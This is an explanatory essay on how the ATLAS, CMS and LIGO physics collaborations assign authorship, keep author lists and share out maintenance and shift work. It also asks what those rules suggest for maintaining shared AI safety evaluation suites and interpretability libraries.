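# Credit, disputes and upkeep in thousand-member science collaborations, and what they suggest for shared AI safety tools

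## Why shared safety tools are compared with physics collaborations

A shared AI safety tool is software that many organisations use to examine AI models but far fewer people maintain. One common kind is the evaluation suite, a maintained set of tests, with the code to run them, that measures what a model can or will do. Another is the interpretability library, which is software for reading and changing the internal activity of a neural network, the connected numerical units that make up such a model. Both raise an old question in science about who should maintain an instrument that everyone relies on, and what those people should get for it. Particle physicists have had written rules on this for decades, in groups that now have thousands of members. Some people who build AI models or study their safety have begun to ask whether those rules would work for their tools too.

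Before releasing a model, a company may want to know whether the model can break into computer systems. Its staff can test this with a suite of practice break-ins. Each exercise places the model on a sealed-off machine with a deliberate security flaw and a hidden string of characters, and the code records whether the model finds the string and how many attempts it needs. A government tester can run the same exercises under the same scoring rules. If the two get different results, either they ran the model differently or the suite has a fault, and someone can find out which.

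An interpretability library helps researchers study what happens inside a model between the input and the answer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model represents whether a sentence is true even when its reply is false. She uses the library to record the activity in each layer while the model processes a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and looks for a pattern that separates the two sets. Then she strengthens or suppresses that pattern and checks whether the model's answers change. She needs this step because a pattern that accompanies true sentences may not affect the reply. Without the library, she would have to write the recording code herself and rewrite much of it for the next model, whose layers are named and arranged differently.

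Both kinds of tool need upkeep. Test questions leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. New models arrive with internal layouts the library cannot handle. A maintainer deals with these problems by reviewing other people's changes, fixing faults and keeping the tool working. A repair that takes a maintainer a week may save every user a week of work, including those who have never contributed code.

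In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define a public good as something that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a public good. Ocean fish are not, because a caught fish is gone, and neither are academic journals, because a publisher can shut out readers who have not paid. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever pays for it gets only a fraction of the benefit, and everyone else can wait for somebody to pay. Blomquist and colleagues expect this waiting, called free riding, among the companies, states and research institutions that might invest in AI safety.

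They count open-source evaluation tools among the things that people can share widely without loss of value, but add that such tools, unlike clean air, are human-made and need active maintenance. Sharing another copy of the software takes almost no effort, but the time a maintainer spends on a stranger's fault report is taken from the maintainer's own research. Freely available code can therefore be severely short of upkeep, and publishing the code does not by itself relieve the shortage.

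The public goods diagnosis has limits. Some safety techniques also help make models more capable, and Blomquist and colleagues note that countries might keep such tools private to preserve an advantage, in which case the tools would no longer be public goods. The theory also allows for an actor that gains enough from a good to pay for it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues have states in mind, but a large AI company or a government institute could fund a test suite in the same way, making a collaboration unnecessary. Users would then depend on that one funder's priorities.

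For university researchers, career incentives make the shortage worse. According to EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026), the Swiss technical university's account of a meeting of people who build open language models, academic careers reward publications, and work on shared infrastructure rarely leads to high-impact papers. The work that collective progress most depends on can therefore be undervalued. Participants said computational science became better at building large-scale experiments once it recognised research software engineers as a profession, and suggested that engineers on open models should likewise count as core intellectual contributors.

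### How a physics collaboration is built

ATLAS is one of two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide. The collider belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. The detector weighs 7,000 tonnes and sits in a cavern 100 metres underground. According to CERN's *ATLAS* page, its six layered subsystems record the paths, momentum and energy of the particles that fly out of each collision.

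CERN and the collaborations it hosts are separate bodies with largely separate funding. *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science* (Wells, 2024) describes this division, which dates from the 1980s. CERN pays for the accelerators from its member states' contributions, with some project money from other countries. A collaboration is a group of institutes, mostly university groups and national laboratories, that provide parts and services in kind for an experiment, run it jointly and publish the results under one name. CERN is typically also a member of the collaborations it hosts.

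Hoecker's *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (2026), the slides of a talk by the physicist who led ATLAS until March 2025, traces the experiment back to a 1984 workshop in Lausanne. Small groups interested in the physics or in some detector technology met, ran simulations and built prototypes, usually on grants they already had. Four proposals for general-purpose detectors eventually reached CERN, and in 1992 two of them merged to form ATLAS. That year the merged group submitted a letter of intent, the step at which a collaboration defines its governance but has not yet settled all its technologies. CERN formally approved construction in 1997, and the collider started up in 2008, about sixteen years after ATLAS had defined its governance.

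After approval, a signed memorandum of understanding sets out what each institute or its funding agency will contribute to construction, operation and eventual dismantling. The agencies mostly promise components, systems or services rather than fixed sums, and they oversee their money through a Resources Review Board led by CERN. New institutes can still join by a defined procedure.

Authority in the collaboration starts with the institutes. Their leaders sit on the collaboration board, where each institute has one vote whatever its size. The board sets policy and elects or endorses the management. The spokesperson is in effect the elected scientific head. The current spokesperson, Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began a two-year term in March 2025, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Steering ATLAS forward with new management* (2025). An executive board includes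 the people in charge of the detector's systems and of activities such as computing and data preparation, all of whom the collaboration board also elects or endorses.

All ATLAS physicists have access to the data and analyse them in working groups organised by subject. There is typically no formal line management. A spokesperson who wants a cooling system repaired depends on people whose home institutes support their work, so the collaboration relies heavily on what those institutes have agreed to in writing and on what their members expect in return.

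The ATLAS Collaboration had over 6,000 scientists, engineers and other professionals in October 2026, according to its *Outstanding achievements of ATLAS members celebrated at CERN* (2026). In February of that year, Hoecker gave its make-up as 248 institutes in 41 countries, about 2,900 scientific authors, 1,200 physics doctoral students and 1,300 engineers and technicians. These groups overlap. The author list is the standing list of members entitled to sign every paper, and in the collaboration's *ATLAS Composition* (2024), 1,967 of the 2,889 people on it held doctorates. Most of the other 900 or so were presumably doctoral students.

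CMS, the collider's other general-purpose experiment, has the same scientific goals as ATLAS but a different detector design. Its collaboration has over 6,000 members from 286 institutes and universities in more than 60 countries.

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration, founded in 1997, searches for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time, using two detectors in the United States and one in Germany. According to the LIGO Laboratory's *Our Collaborations* page, the collaboration has over 1,200 scientists from more than 100 institutions in 18 countries, and the laboratory is its largest member.

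By Wells's account, experiments at CERN in the 1960s had some ten people. The largest collaborations now have more than 3,000 scientists each. In a team of ten, everyone knows who fixed the electronics. The 2012 paper in which ATLAS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson particle listed 2,932 authors alphabetically and didn't show who had done what. Collaborations of that size need rules for much of what small groups settle by memory and goodwill.

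The rules also have to hold when there is nothing new to discover. The collider shut down at the end of June 2026 for an upgrade and is due back in 2030. Engineers will remove and replace 1.2 kilometres of magnets and components, according to *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'* (Banks, 2026). In the meantime, ATLAS members are replacing the detector's entire inner tracker, years before anyone can publish a result that depends on it.

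### Who has drawn the comparison

Hoecker gave his talk in Lausanne on 9 February 2026, as the opening keynote at a meeting of groups that build open language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The programme of the Swiss AI Initiative's *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* included the Swiss model Apertus, Olmo from the American institute Ai2 and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. These groups compete, and the organisers wanted to know what lasting collaboration between them might look like.

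Hoecker ended with ten lessons. Some concern authority, advising leaders to enable people rather than control them, let leadership follow expertise and contribution, and make hard choices transparently. Hard choices are a recurring problem in physics because rival detector technologies may each have many person-years of work behind them, and dropping one is painful in a group that decides by consensus. Hoecker advises settling and announcing the criteria, the decision process and the timetable before anyone starts arguing over the options.

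He also told the model builders that groups earn trust by keeping their commitments and working in the open, that a robust solution on time is better than a perfect one that comes too late, and that they should plan early for the move from research to production. He admitted that physicists often begin that move too late themselves, and that expert reviewers too rarely recommend stopping a weak project. His list also includes investing in early-career people, remembering the human side, and anchoring the work in stable, neutral institutions. Its first item is to collaborate out of necessity, because very large projects exceed the capacity of any single group.

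This is testimony from someone who ran a successful collaboration, and he doesn't compare it with others that followed the same precepts and failed. It is good evidence of what ATLAS's leaders believe holds the collaboration together, but weaker evidence that they are right. His listeners also build models, which are much larger projects than a test suite or an interpretability library. None of the ten lessons deals with who signs a paper or who takes on the maintenance. The slides mention both subjects earlier, but only in passing, as when he notes that funding agencies share the running costs according to the number of authors.

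The lesson about necessity fits safety tools least well. The institutes in ATLAS came together, and stay together, because no university could build it alone. A capable group of five can write an evaluation suite. If such a tool needs a collaboration at all, it needs one later, when hundreds of people depend on it and the five have moved on to other work. The model builders in Lausanne had a similar difficulty. In EPFL's account, some thought frontier work needs a small, tightly coordinated core team, while others wanted many contributors experimenting in parallel.

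People in AI safety also make this comparison, under the name "big science". The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the term in 1961 for research that needs large sums of money, many people and heavy infrastructure. Some big science is top-down, meaning that a government sets a goal and gathers the talent, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. Particle physics experiments are the standard example of the bottom-up kind, because scientists pooled their resources for an instrument that none of them could afford alone and went to governments together.

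Advocates of bottom-up big science for AI safety point out that the field is scattered. The large AI companies hold most of the computing power and share less and less of what they learn. Small organisations and independent researchers have far fewer resources and often pursue separate research programmes, and the groups have no common objective. The advocates fear that if a government or company imposed one, it would fix the field's methods before anyone knows which dangers matter most. They would rather start with small joint projects, in which basic scientists and safety researchers work on one shared problem, and let these link up over time. A few go further and propose a "CERN for AI".

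One objection is that basic research may take longer than AI development allows. Another is that a big project can take funding from other research. Physicists who studied solids and liquids made that argument to the US Congress against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after its costs rose sharply.

Physics collaborations were only partly bottom-up. Scientists proposed ATLAS to CERN, a laboratory that governments had founded in 1954 and that already had a council, a budget and review committees. Hoecker calls this stable framework essential to the experiments' success. Shared safety tools have no obvious equivalent, and a host like CERN may be harder to copy than the collaboration itself.

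Anyone setting up, funding or judging such a tool needs to know what rules ATLAS, CMS and LIGO apply to credit, upkeep, money and disagreement, and how well those rules have worked. They also need to know which rules would still work for software that five people can write, that competitors share, and that has no collider to keep its users working together.

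## Deciding who signs the papers

In most sciences people sign a paper because they worked on it, but members of ATLAS, CMS and LIGO sign because they have earned a place on the collaboration's author list. Their names then go on nearly every paper that reports the collaboration's results, including papers on subjects they have never worked on. ATLAS published 755 articles in particle and nuclear physics journals between 2010 and 2018, or about seven a month, according to *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019). At that rate, nobody could decide authorship separately for each paper with nearly 3,000 people to consider. The collaborations instead decide once for each person, with rules on who gets onto the list, how long a name stays there and when a paper may go out with fewer names.

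### Getting onto the list

CMS has the authorship rules closest to a checklist. According to its *Authorship* page, anyone who registered after 1 January 2015 must spend at least a year in the collaboration as a doctoral student or scientist before signing papers. They must also do six months of service work, meaning work that keeps an experiment running and its data usable rather than analysis of the data for a result. People who registered after 1 July 2025 need only four months of service work. For physicists and engineers, someone must also have paid the fee towards the detector's upkeep.

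A member who meets the conditions becomes an author automatically. The team leader at her institute receives an email and can block her by setting her status to "Author No". An institute can also put a newcomer's application on hold at registration, which spares the institute the extra service duties. A hold suits people who may not stay long enough to sign a paper. When the team leader lifts it, the remaining duties fall due and the one-year wait begins. The CMS collaboration board defines authorship and appoints an Authorship Committee, which receives requests for exceptions.

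ATLAS asks each newcomer to complete an authorship qualification project. This is always a technical or service task, according to ATLAS's *JENAS* (2020), a set of written answers to a European working group on how large experiments recognise individuals. Argonne National Laboratory's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* includes checking the software that reconstructs jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision, and turning the layout files for the new inner tracker into engineering drawings. The leader of the relevant detector or software project has to approve the details.

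According to the ATLAS registration form (2017), the local team leader chose the task and contacted a technical supervisor to get it started. ATLAS has since changed its policy. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025) describes how the collaboration's programmers rebuilt the software that tracks members' progress towards authorship, partly to implement the new policy and partly to make later changes easier. Newcomers should therefore follow the current rules rather than the 2017 form.

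*A continuous integration and web framework* (2020) describes how ATLAS draws up a list of qualified members for each paper as of a set reference date. People who have not qualified can sometimes sign a single paper. In ATLAS's *From internship to authorship*, a student says her calculations for a study of top quarks earned her "exceptional authorship" of that paper, shortly before she began her qualification task. ATLAS credits scientists outside the collaboration with a reference, an acknowledgement or co-authorship, depending on the type and amount of work they did.

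LIGO measures effort to decide who signs its papers. In the August text of its policies, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023) requires a member to devote at least half of her research effort to the collaboration for at least a year. Her LIGO research must also average at least seven hours a week. The collaboration checks the hours by multiplying three fractions: how much of a full-time job she holds, how much of that job is research, and how much of the research is for LIGO. For a 35-hour week, the product must be at least 0.2. A full-time postdoc who only does research and gives half of it to LIGO scores 0.5, or 17.5 hours. A professor whose teaching leaves 40 per cent of her time for research, and who gives half of that to LIGO, scores exactly 0.2. If teaching leaves her only 30 per cent, she has to give two-thirds of it to LIGO. Either way, she may do nearly all of her LIGO work in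 one summer.

The earlier policy of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2018) had no seven-hour minimum, so someone with very little research time could in principle qualify with half of it. Both texts extend authorship to engineers and technicians who made important contributions to designing, building or running the detectors. CMS and ATLAS require individuals to do service work to qualify as authors, but neither LIGO text does. The 2023 text instead asks for service work from each group as a whole. The requirement of half one's research time also appears in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Join the LSC*. The finer details may have changed, because Freise, Tanner and colleagues (2026) issued version 12 of the *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration* on 4 September.

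All these procedures give an institute's own leader a good deal of power over its junior members. In LIGO, the lead scientist of each group typically reports who qualifies. A postdoc who thinks her group has wrongly left her off the author list is supposed to raise it first with the group's author contact, who is typically that same lead scientist. Then the Elections and Membership Committee makes a recommendation and the spokesperson decides. The one safeguard is that the committee sends the draft list to the whole collaboration for corrections before the spokesperson approves it.

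### One postdoc's dates

LIGO publishes a new author list every 15 February and 15 August. Suppose a postdoc joins a LIGO group on 1 September 2023, on a two-year contract, and the 2023 rules apply throughout. She is too late for the February 2024 list, which only includes people who joined before 15 June 2023. The cutoff for the August 2024 list is 15 December 2023, so she will be on it if she has given more than half her research effort to LIGO since she arrived. By then she will have waited eleven and a half months.

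Each full-collaboration paper carries the author list that was current on the day its writers first submitted it for internal review. A paper submitted in July 2024 therefore goes out without her name, even if it reaches a journal in 2025 and she made half the plots, though the analysis group can ask the management team to add her to that one paper. If the paper was submitted on 20 August, she signs it whether or not she worked on it.

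She leaves on 31 August 2025. Each August list keeps former authors who left after 15 August of the previous year, so the August 2026 list still includes her. That list stays current until 15 February 2027, so the last papers with her name on them can enter review more than seventeen months after her contract ends, and they will appear later than that. She works for LIGO for 24 months and is on the current list for 30 months.

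Joining on 15 December instead of 14 December lengthens a member's wait for her first author list from eight months to fourteen. Leaving on 16 August instead of 15 August extends her place on the list from twelve months to eighteen. The collaboration expects these extremes to be rare because many appointments begin in September, and it chose the dates to favour authors slightly.

ATLAS keeps a departing member's name on its author list for one year. Keeping names on this long after people leave makes sense in both places because results arrive slowly. ATLAS acknowledges that its review of a paper can outlast a student's or postdoc's time in the collaboration. Without the extra time, people who took the data would often be left off the papers that use it.

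### Alphabetical order and the right to stay off

In many fields the first name on a paper belongs to the person who did most of the work. ATLAS lists its authors alphabetically, both on its papers and on the internal notes that back them up. It explains that a published result needs a long chain of work, from building and calibrating the detector through software and simulation to writing the article, and it regards all members as "equal shareholders" of the data. Members sometimes suggest changing the system. ATLAS told the European working group that opinions vary but the present system is generally appreciated, and that in no case would it want to give up alphabetical order.

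LIGO's list is normally alphabetical too. If a journal wants a corresponding author from LIGO, the policy is to give the spokesperson's office address without a personal name. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) introduces the latest catalogue of gravitational-wave signals found by LIGO and its partners Virgo, in Italy, and KAGRA, in Japan. Its byline lists the three collaborations, and the names of individual people are at the end of the paper.

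The order means nobody has to rank a colleague who spent three years on a cooling system against one who spent three months on the final fit, a practical advantage that neither collaboration stresses. Readers also learn nothing about a person's contribution from the position of their name.

A LIGO member entitled to sign a paper may ask to have her name left off. The collaboration does not treat this as disagreement with the paper unless she gives that as her reason. Some members have reversed the default and appear only on papers they ask to sign. Members can therefore avoid signing work they had no part in without a dispute, but their publication lists will grow more slowly than those of colleagues who sign every paper.

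### Papers with fewer names

LIGO members can petition for a shorter author list when a paper is about methods. The 2023 policies give the examples of developing algorithms on unpublished data, deciding which stretches of data are too noisy to use, hardware injections and calibration. In a hardware injection, staff move the detector's mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave and see whether the analysis finds it. Calibration means working out how an instrument's readings relate to the true quantity, and how uncertain that relation is.

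These papers may not contain new observational results, but they may include estimates of the background from noise. Analysts make these estimates by shifting one detector's data in time against another's by more than a wave would need to travel between them, so any signal that still appears in both must be a coincidence. The co-chairs of the Editorial Board decide on each petition with the spokesperson and post their reasons on the paper's page. In August 2025 the LIGO Scientific Collaboration added a third co-chair and two more ordinary members to the board.

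If a paper would name more than a tenth of LIGO's members as authors, LIGO treats it as everyone's work and all eligible members sign it, although the spokesperson may agree to list the main authors first.

LIGO members may also publish under their own names from data the collaboration has already released, as long as they do not get ahead of a paper the collaboration is planning. In May 2023 the leaders of the group that studies merging black holes and neutron stars advised members not to sign any paper that used LIGO's public information to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, if it would come out before the collaboration's own paper on the subject. A member who had helped an outside team with such a measurement would have had to decline authorship.

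LIGO uses a two-part author list for some instrument papers. Occasionally a few people use the detectors to test an improvement or study the physics of the instrument, relying on a much larger group that built the detectors and keeps them running. The people who conceived and carried out the project sign first, in an order they choose, and the builders and operators follow alphabetically. The LIGO Laboratory's operations managers keep the second list, and since the third observing run they have assembled one for each run. People qualify by doing significant work on the current detectors, such as making or installing parts, commissioning, or maintenance.

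The two-part list loses the least information of all these arrangements. It shows who ran the project, and the people who looked after the detector still sign. It works because an experiment on the instrument is fairly easy to distinguish from the instrument's upkeep. That distinction would not be easy in a search for new particles, where the people calibrating the detector shape the result at every stage.

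ATLAS is stricter. Its detector and other technical groups may publish with limited author lists if their papers meet certain criteria, but in 2020 no such paper could use ATLAS data or ATLAS's simulated collisions. Physicists generate simulated collisions by computer to compare with real ones, and they often want to test ideas for identifying particles better on the simulated ones first.

In 2019 ATLAS set up a group to consider allowing short author lists on technical papers that used its simulated collisions and internal analysis tools. The group looked at how ATLAS benefits from methods developed outside its own structure, how the change would affect careers and recruitment, and whether such papers would make technical work more attractive. After four months it recommended against the change. Its members feared that people would turn to quick tool papers and neglect calibration, which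 takes long commitment and is sometimes tedious. They also expected quarrels over which work deserved a short paper and whose names should go on it. They thought the change was unlikely to bring new people into calibration and the other technical work ATLAS depends on.

ATLAS's general concern is that short author lists often reward only the last step of an analysis and leave out the people whose earlier work made it possible. In *Some feedback from ATLAS*, De Almeida Dias and Vincter (2020) warned that a related proposal, to publish the internal notes that record who worked on each analysis, could create a "two-tiered system" and eventually lead to the loss of people who know the hardware and software.

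These predictions were not based on a trial, and LIGO's practice casts some doubt on one of them. LIGO has accepted petitions for short author lists on calibration papers since at least 2018, so the people doing that slow work can publish it under their own names. The trade-off that worried the ATLAS group depends on which papers qualify, and a collaboration could write the rule to favour calibration over quick tools. The fear of quarrels is harder to answer, because ATLAS has more than twice as many authors as LIGO has members, and a handful of co-chairs could not easily judge petitions from all of them.

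Some of the evidence for short author lists comes from ATLAS. After a European committee of particle physicists ran a survey, ATLAS noted that its members were dissatisfied with their chances to show creativity outside the collaboration. It also conceded that the long approval process for papers using unusual techniques may discourage people from trying them. A postdoc with a new method and eighteen months left on her contract has reason to want a four-author paper, and ATLAS might not lose much by letting her write one on simulated data.

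### Who did what, and who answers for it

The main objection to these lists predates the present collaborations' results. In 2001 the information scientist Blaise Cronin called the growth of very long author lists "hyperauthorship". Readers have traditionally taken a signature to mean that a person contributed to the work and will answer for it. When a paper lists 3,000 names in alphabetical order, readers can't safely assume that a given person contributed to a particular result, and it is hard to see what it would mean for that person to answer for it.

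Medical journals have tried to keep both meanings. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to have made a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to the data, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The University of Antwerp, which follows these criteria, counts collecting data only if it took substantial intellectual input. PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, has applied the committee's advice that collecting data, obtaining funding or supervising a group does not alone make someone an author.

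Few members of a physics collaboration would meet the medical criteria for authorship on any given paper. A LIGO technician who kept the vacuum system working for a year made the data possible but probably revised nothing. Members can comment on drafts, and a generous editor might count that as revision, but a working physicist can't comment usefully on seven papers a month. The conflict seldom becomes serious, because institutions defer to the customs of each field. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, bases its advice on the medical criteria but leaves the decision to the researchers, in line with their field's standards and the publisher's requirements.

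In interviews at CERN in the summer of 2004, people from ATLAS and CMS disagreed about who belonged on the author list. One asked whether it should include an engineer who had worked on one special part, or a physicist who had never been to the experiment. Some said that, in practice, people qualified through work done by anyone at their institute. Senior physicists were spending the last years of their careers building ATLAS so that younger colleagues at home could join once there were data. The interviews also suggested that alphabetical lists unintentionally led universities to rely on reputation and private recommendation when hiring and promoting, because the lists could not help them choose between individuals.

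CMS's present rule addresses part of this by requiring service from the member herself. Under that rule, a person earns a signature through labour, whereas under the medical criteria a signature is a claim to have shaped a particular piece of work. Much of the argument about hyperauthorship comes from this difference, and better entry rules will not remove it.

The collaborations reply that the result belongs to everyone, because nobody could have produced it without the detector. They add that individual work is recorded. ATLAS lists the analysis team in the internal note behind each paper, which members, but not outsiders, can consult when writing a reference.

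In a report on authorship, the particle physics commission of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP, 2008) proposed that collaborations might publish a web page for each paper, detailing who had contributed. In 2020, ATLAS still opposed making its notes public. It argued that information about the final analysis is easy to collect but information about technical work is not, so publishing only what is easy to collect would shift credit towards the analysts. This is a good argument against releasing the notes as they stand, but a weaker one against IUPAP's proposal, because the web page was to cover operation, calibration and computing as well as analysis.

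Journals outside physics already collect this kind of information. PLOS requires a statement of what each author did, using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles such as visualization and drafting the text. Outsiders can use these statements to check authorship. *Beyond authorship* (2025) compared the roles declared in *PLOS ONE* with criteria for authorship and looked for papers on which some authors did not meet them. The byline of an ATLAS paper does not contain enough information for that check.

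A role statement for 3,000 people would be long, and much of it would repeat from paper to paper. A collaboration could probably replace it with one public record, updated each year, of who built, ran and calibrated what, and a short statement in each paper naming the analysis team. ATLAS's worry about two tiers would still apply if hiring committees read only the short statements.

The collaborations have a better case on who answers for a paper. Short author lists do not guarantee clear responsibility. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore resigned as president of Rockefeller University in 1991 amid accusations that a co-author had fabricated data in a paper they had both signed. An appeals panel later cleared her. The medical editors' test of accountability is that an author will make sure questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. A collaboration with a standing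 office, an internal review and thousands of people who know the detector is well placed to do that, even after the postdoc who ran the analysis has left physics. An outsider who finds a mistake in a table can write to the spokesperson and expect somebody to look into it, but she can't tell from the paper who made the table.

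## Sharing out the maintenance work

CMS and ATLAS require newcomers to do service work before they can sign papers, but each person meets that requirement only once, and a detector needs maintenance every year. Someone has to staff the control room overnight, check whether the latest data are usable, and repair software whose author has left physics. No spokesperson can order any of the 3,000 authors to do these things, so the large collaborations make each institute responsible for a share of the work. They list the tasks, give each a weight in hours or months, divide the total among the institutes, record what people do, and follow up with institutes that fall behind.

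### Operation tasks in ATLAS

By 2006 ATLAS members could see that running their detector would take a very large effort, and institutes wanted to know in advance how much of it they would have to do. A working group of the collaboration board, led by Norman McCubbin, came up with the "operation task", ATLAS's form of service work, which covers running and maintaining the detector and processing its data. The board approved the scheme in February 2007, and Steinar Stapnes of the University of Oslo explained it to members in *Operation tasks in ATLAS* (ATLAS e-News, 2008).

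The leaders of each detector system and activity drew up the lists, which included control-room shifts, calibration runs, data-quality checks, hardware maintenance, software upkeep and the production of simulated collisions. They also separated tasks by skill. A normally competent member can learn a "shifter" task within a few weeks, whereas an "expert" task takes long training or deep knowledge of one area. A small panel appointed by the collaboration board oversees the estimates and the sharing of the work. Members book their shifts through a web tool that also records each member's hours worked, institute and funding agency.

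An institute's share depends on its head count on 30 September of the previous year. Under the 2007 scheme, ATLAS counted members who were authors or qualifying to become authors, weighted each student at 0.75, and asked slightly more of newly joined groups. It settled the final balance for each funding agency, so an institute that did too little could escape notice if others with the same funder did more.

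*ATLAS Operation Tasks* (2016), a set of slides from the ATLAS group at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich, calculates how much work one institute owed. By then ATLAS had three classes of task. Class 1 was shifts in the main control room, with nights and weekends counting 1.3 times as much. Class 2 was other shifts, such as remote, on-call and computing shifts, and ATLAS added both kinds of shift together. Class 3 was expert work, including the projects by which newcomers qualify as authors. With 32 authors, the institute owed 456 eight-hour shifts and 8.22 full-time equivalents (FTE) of expert work for the year, or about 14 shifts and a quarter of a full-time job per author.

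The institute's muon team had 11 of the 32 authors and took on 157 of the shifts and 2.8 FTE. Some of the 11 were no longer active, but several people who could not yet sign papers were already contributing, so the team divided the work among about 15 people. Those who could travel to CERN were to take more of the control-room shifts, and those who could not were to do more of the expert work.

### Months in CMS, hours in LIGO

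CMS calls its service work Experimental Physics Responsibilities. Its constitution (CMS, 2015) ties each institute's duty to the number of people there who are entitled to sign all physics papers. The spokesperson updates the requirements every year, the collaboration board approves them, and each institute's team leader decides who does what. CMS now describes the duty as depending on the number of authors with doctorates, which would lighten the load on groups with many students.

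The quota changes from year to year. *Services and Shifts*, a log kept by SPRACE, a São Paulo group in CMS, lists three months of work per author in 2011 and four months in 2018 and 2019. Within that total, central shifts have their own quota, counted in credits. A day shift monitoring the computing earns one credit on a weekday and 1.5 on a weekend, and 21.7 credits equal a month of work. Each author had to earn 2.4 shift credits in 2013, 10.6 in 2015 and 2.6 in 2019. The collider was shut down for most of 2013 and all of 2019, so there was much less to monitor.

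Credit also goes to people who are not yet authors. According to CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website*, work by a member whose authorship application is on hold counts for both the member and the institute. A team leader whose institute owes a lot of work therefore has a good reason to have a new student start this work early.

In its 2023 policies, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration expects each group to spend an average of at least 7 × N hours a week on infrastructure and operations, where N is the number of people in the group, excluding undergraduates, students who are not authors, administrative staff and emeritus members. That part of the text was still labelled "under development", so later versions may differ. Because the requirement applies to the group as a whole, a professor can do none of this work if a technician in her group does 14 hours a week.

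A yearly review determines how the hours are used. About two months before the groups' plans are due, a committee updates the collaboration's programme and the council approves it. Each division then breaks its part into tasks in a white paper. Group leaders submit work plans based on these tasks for the working group chairs to approve. About three weeks after the deadline, a panel of chairs reviews all the plans. Group leaders then have two or three weeks to make changes before LIGO's directorate signs off. In exceptional circumstances the spokesperson, after consulting the panel, may let a group do less.

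### One group's debt under three sets of rules

A group of ten might have two professors, three postdocs, three doctoral students who are authors, one undergraduate and one administrator. In LIGO, N is then 8 and the group owes 56 hours a week. Over 52 weeks that is 2,912 hours, or 1.4 people working 40 hours a week without holidays. If two of the doctoral students are not yet authors, N falls to 6 and the group owes 42 hours a week.

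A CMS group with the same eight authors would owe 32 months of work a year at the 2018 rate, or about 5,550 hours using the São Paulo group's count of 21.7 eight-hour days to a month. In ATLAS, these eight authors would owe 114 shifts and 2.06 FTE of expert work at the rates in the Munich slides.

| Collaboration | Rule | Debt for eight authors | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO (2023) | 7 hours a week for each counted member | 2,912 hours a year | 56 |
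| CMS (2018) | 4 months a year for each author | 32 months | about 107 |
| ATLAS (2016) | 14.25 shifts and 0.257 FTE a year for each author | 114 shifts and 2.06 FTE | about 100 |

The ATLAS figure assumes that a full-time person works 40 hours a week. The Munich slides define an FTE as eight hours on each of 365 days, which would raise the debt to about 133 hours a week. The São Paulo log counts 260 days a year. CLAS, a smaller collaboration at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, tells its members that 0.025 FTE means 40 hours, so a full FTE is 1,600 hours. Because an FTE can mean 1,600, 2,080 or 2,920 hours a year, it would be better to write quotas in hours, as LIGO does.

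LIGO's load is lighter partly because the LIGO Laboratory employs staff to run the two American detectors. Even so, it can be heavy for people with little research time. A professor who only just qualifies as an author works seven hours a week on LIGO, and if her group split its required infrastructure and operations work evenly, that work would take all seven. Others in the group have to do part of her share. ePIC, which is designing a detector for a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, ran into the same problem while drafting its rules. After members objected to an average of 0.2 FTE per author, ePIC (2024) proposed 0.15, with exceptions on request, because teaching faculty would struggle to do more.

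### What counts as upkeep

LIGO counts many kinds of work as infrastructure. In LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *The LSC Standards and Services White Paper (Autumn 2024 edition)* (2024), the label applies to tasks such as serving as spokesperson, running elections, maintaining the author list, reviewing papers and presentations, mentoring, judging posters, organising social events at meetings and writing for the collaboration's magazine. It even applies to a lead scientist's management of her own group. A collaboration needs people to do these things, and few would volunteer for the elections committee if the work didn't count. But the list is so broad that a group could fill a good part of its 56 hours without anyone working on a detector or its software.

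LIGO is stricter about software. If a group promises software in its memorandum of understanding, the commitment is not complete until the code is open source, so a private script earns no credit, however many hours it took.

CLAS's November 2025 guidelines set how much working time members can claim for each kind of reviewing and coordinating. They allow 0.06 FTE for a week as run coordinator, the person in charge while the detector takes data. By CLAS's conversion that is 96 hours, which makes sense only for someone on call day and night. The first round of reviewing an analysis note counts for up to 0.05 FTE, and reviewing a conference paper counts for no more than 0.01. A reviewer who needs longer has to explain why in the report.

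Some credit is not based on hours worked. In 2012 the São Paulo group calculated that the disk storage it provided for CMS data was worth 12.7 months of service. Its 2018 log lists the same 12.7 months for running the computing site, with 2.54 months credited to each of five people. The match suggests that the credit still came from the equipment. It made up more than a third of the 33.2 months the group delivered in 2018, when 32 were required. CMS needs people to keep its computing sites running, but the five equal entries don't show which of the five knows how to fix the site.

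### Unfilled shifts and inflated hours

When ATLAS first described its operation tasks in full, in 2008, they came to more than 600 FTE, and less than half of that work had names assigned to it. The real shortfall was smaller, because many people were doing the work but had not entered it in the tool. Later gaps are harder to dismiss. ATLAS (2022) reported about 80 per cent coverage of the round-the-clock shifts monitoring its worldwide computing system. At that rate, about four of the 21 eight-hour shifts in a week are unstaffed.

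How people book shifts decides who gets the bad ones. In most collaborations, members sign up when the calendar opens, first come, first served. Benslama (2026), in *Proposing, never assigning*, argues that this rewards speed. The popular shifts go within minutes, the unpopular ones are left to whoever feels responsible, and members in a distant time zone may be asleep when booking opens. The Munich slides include the advice "We have to be fast" for when the muon shifts come out.

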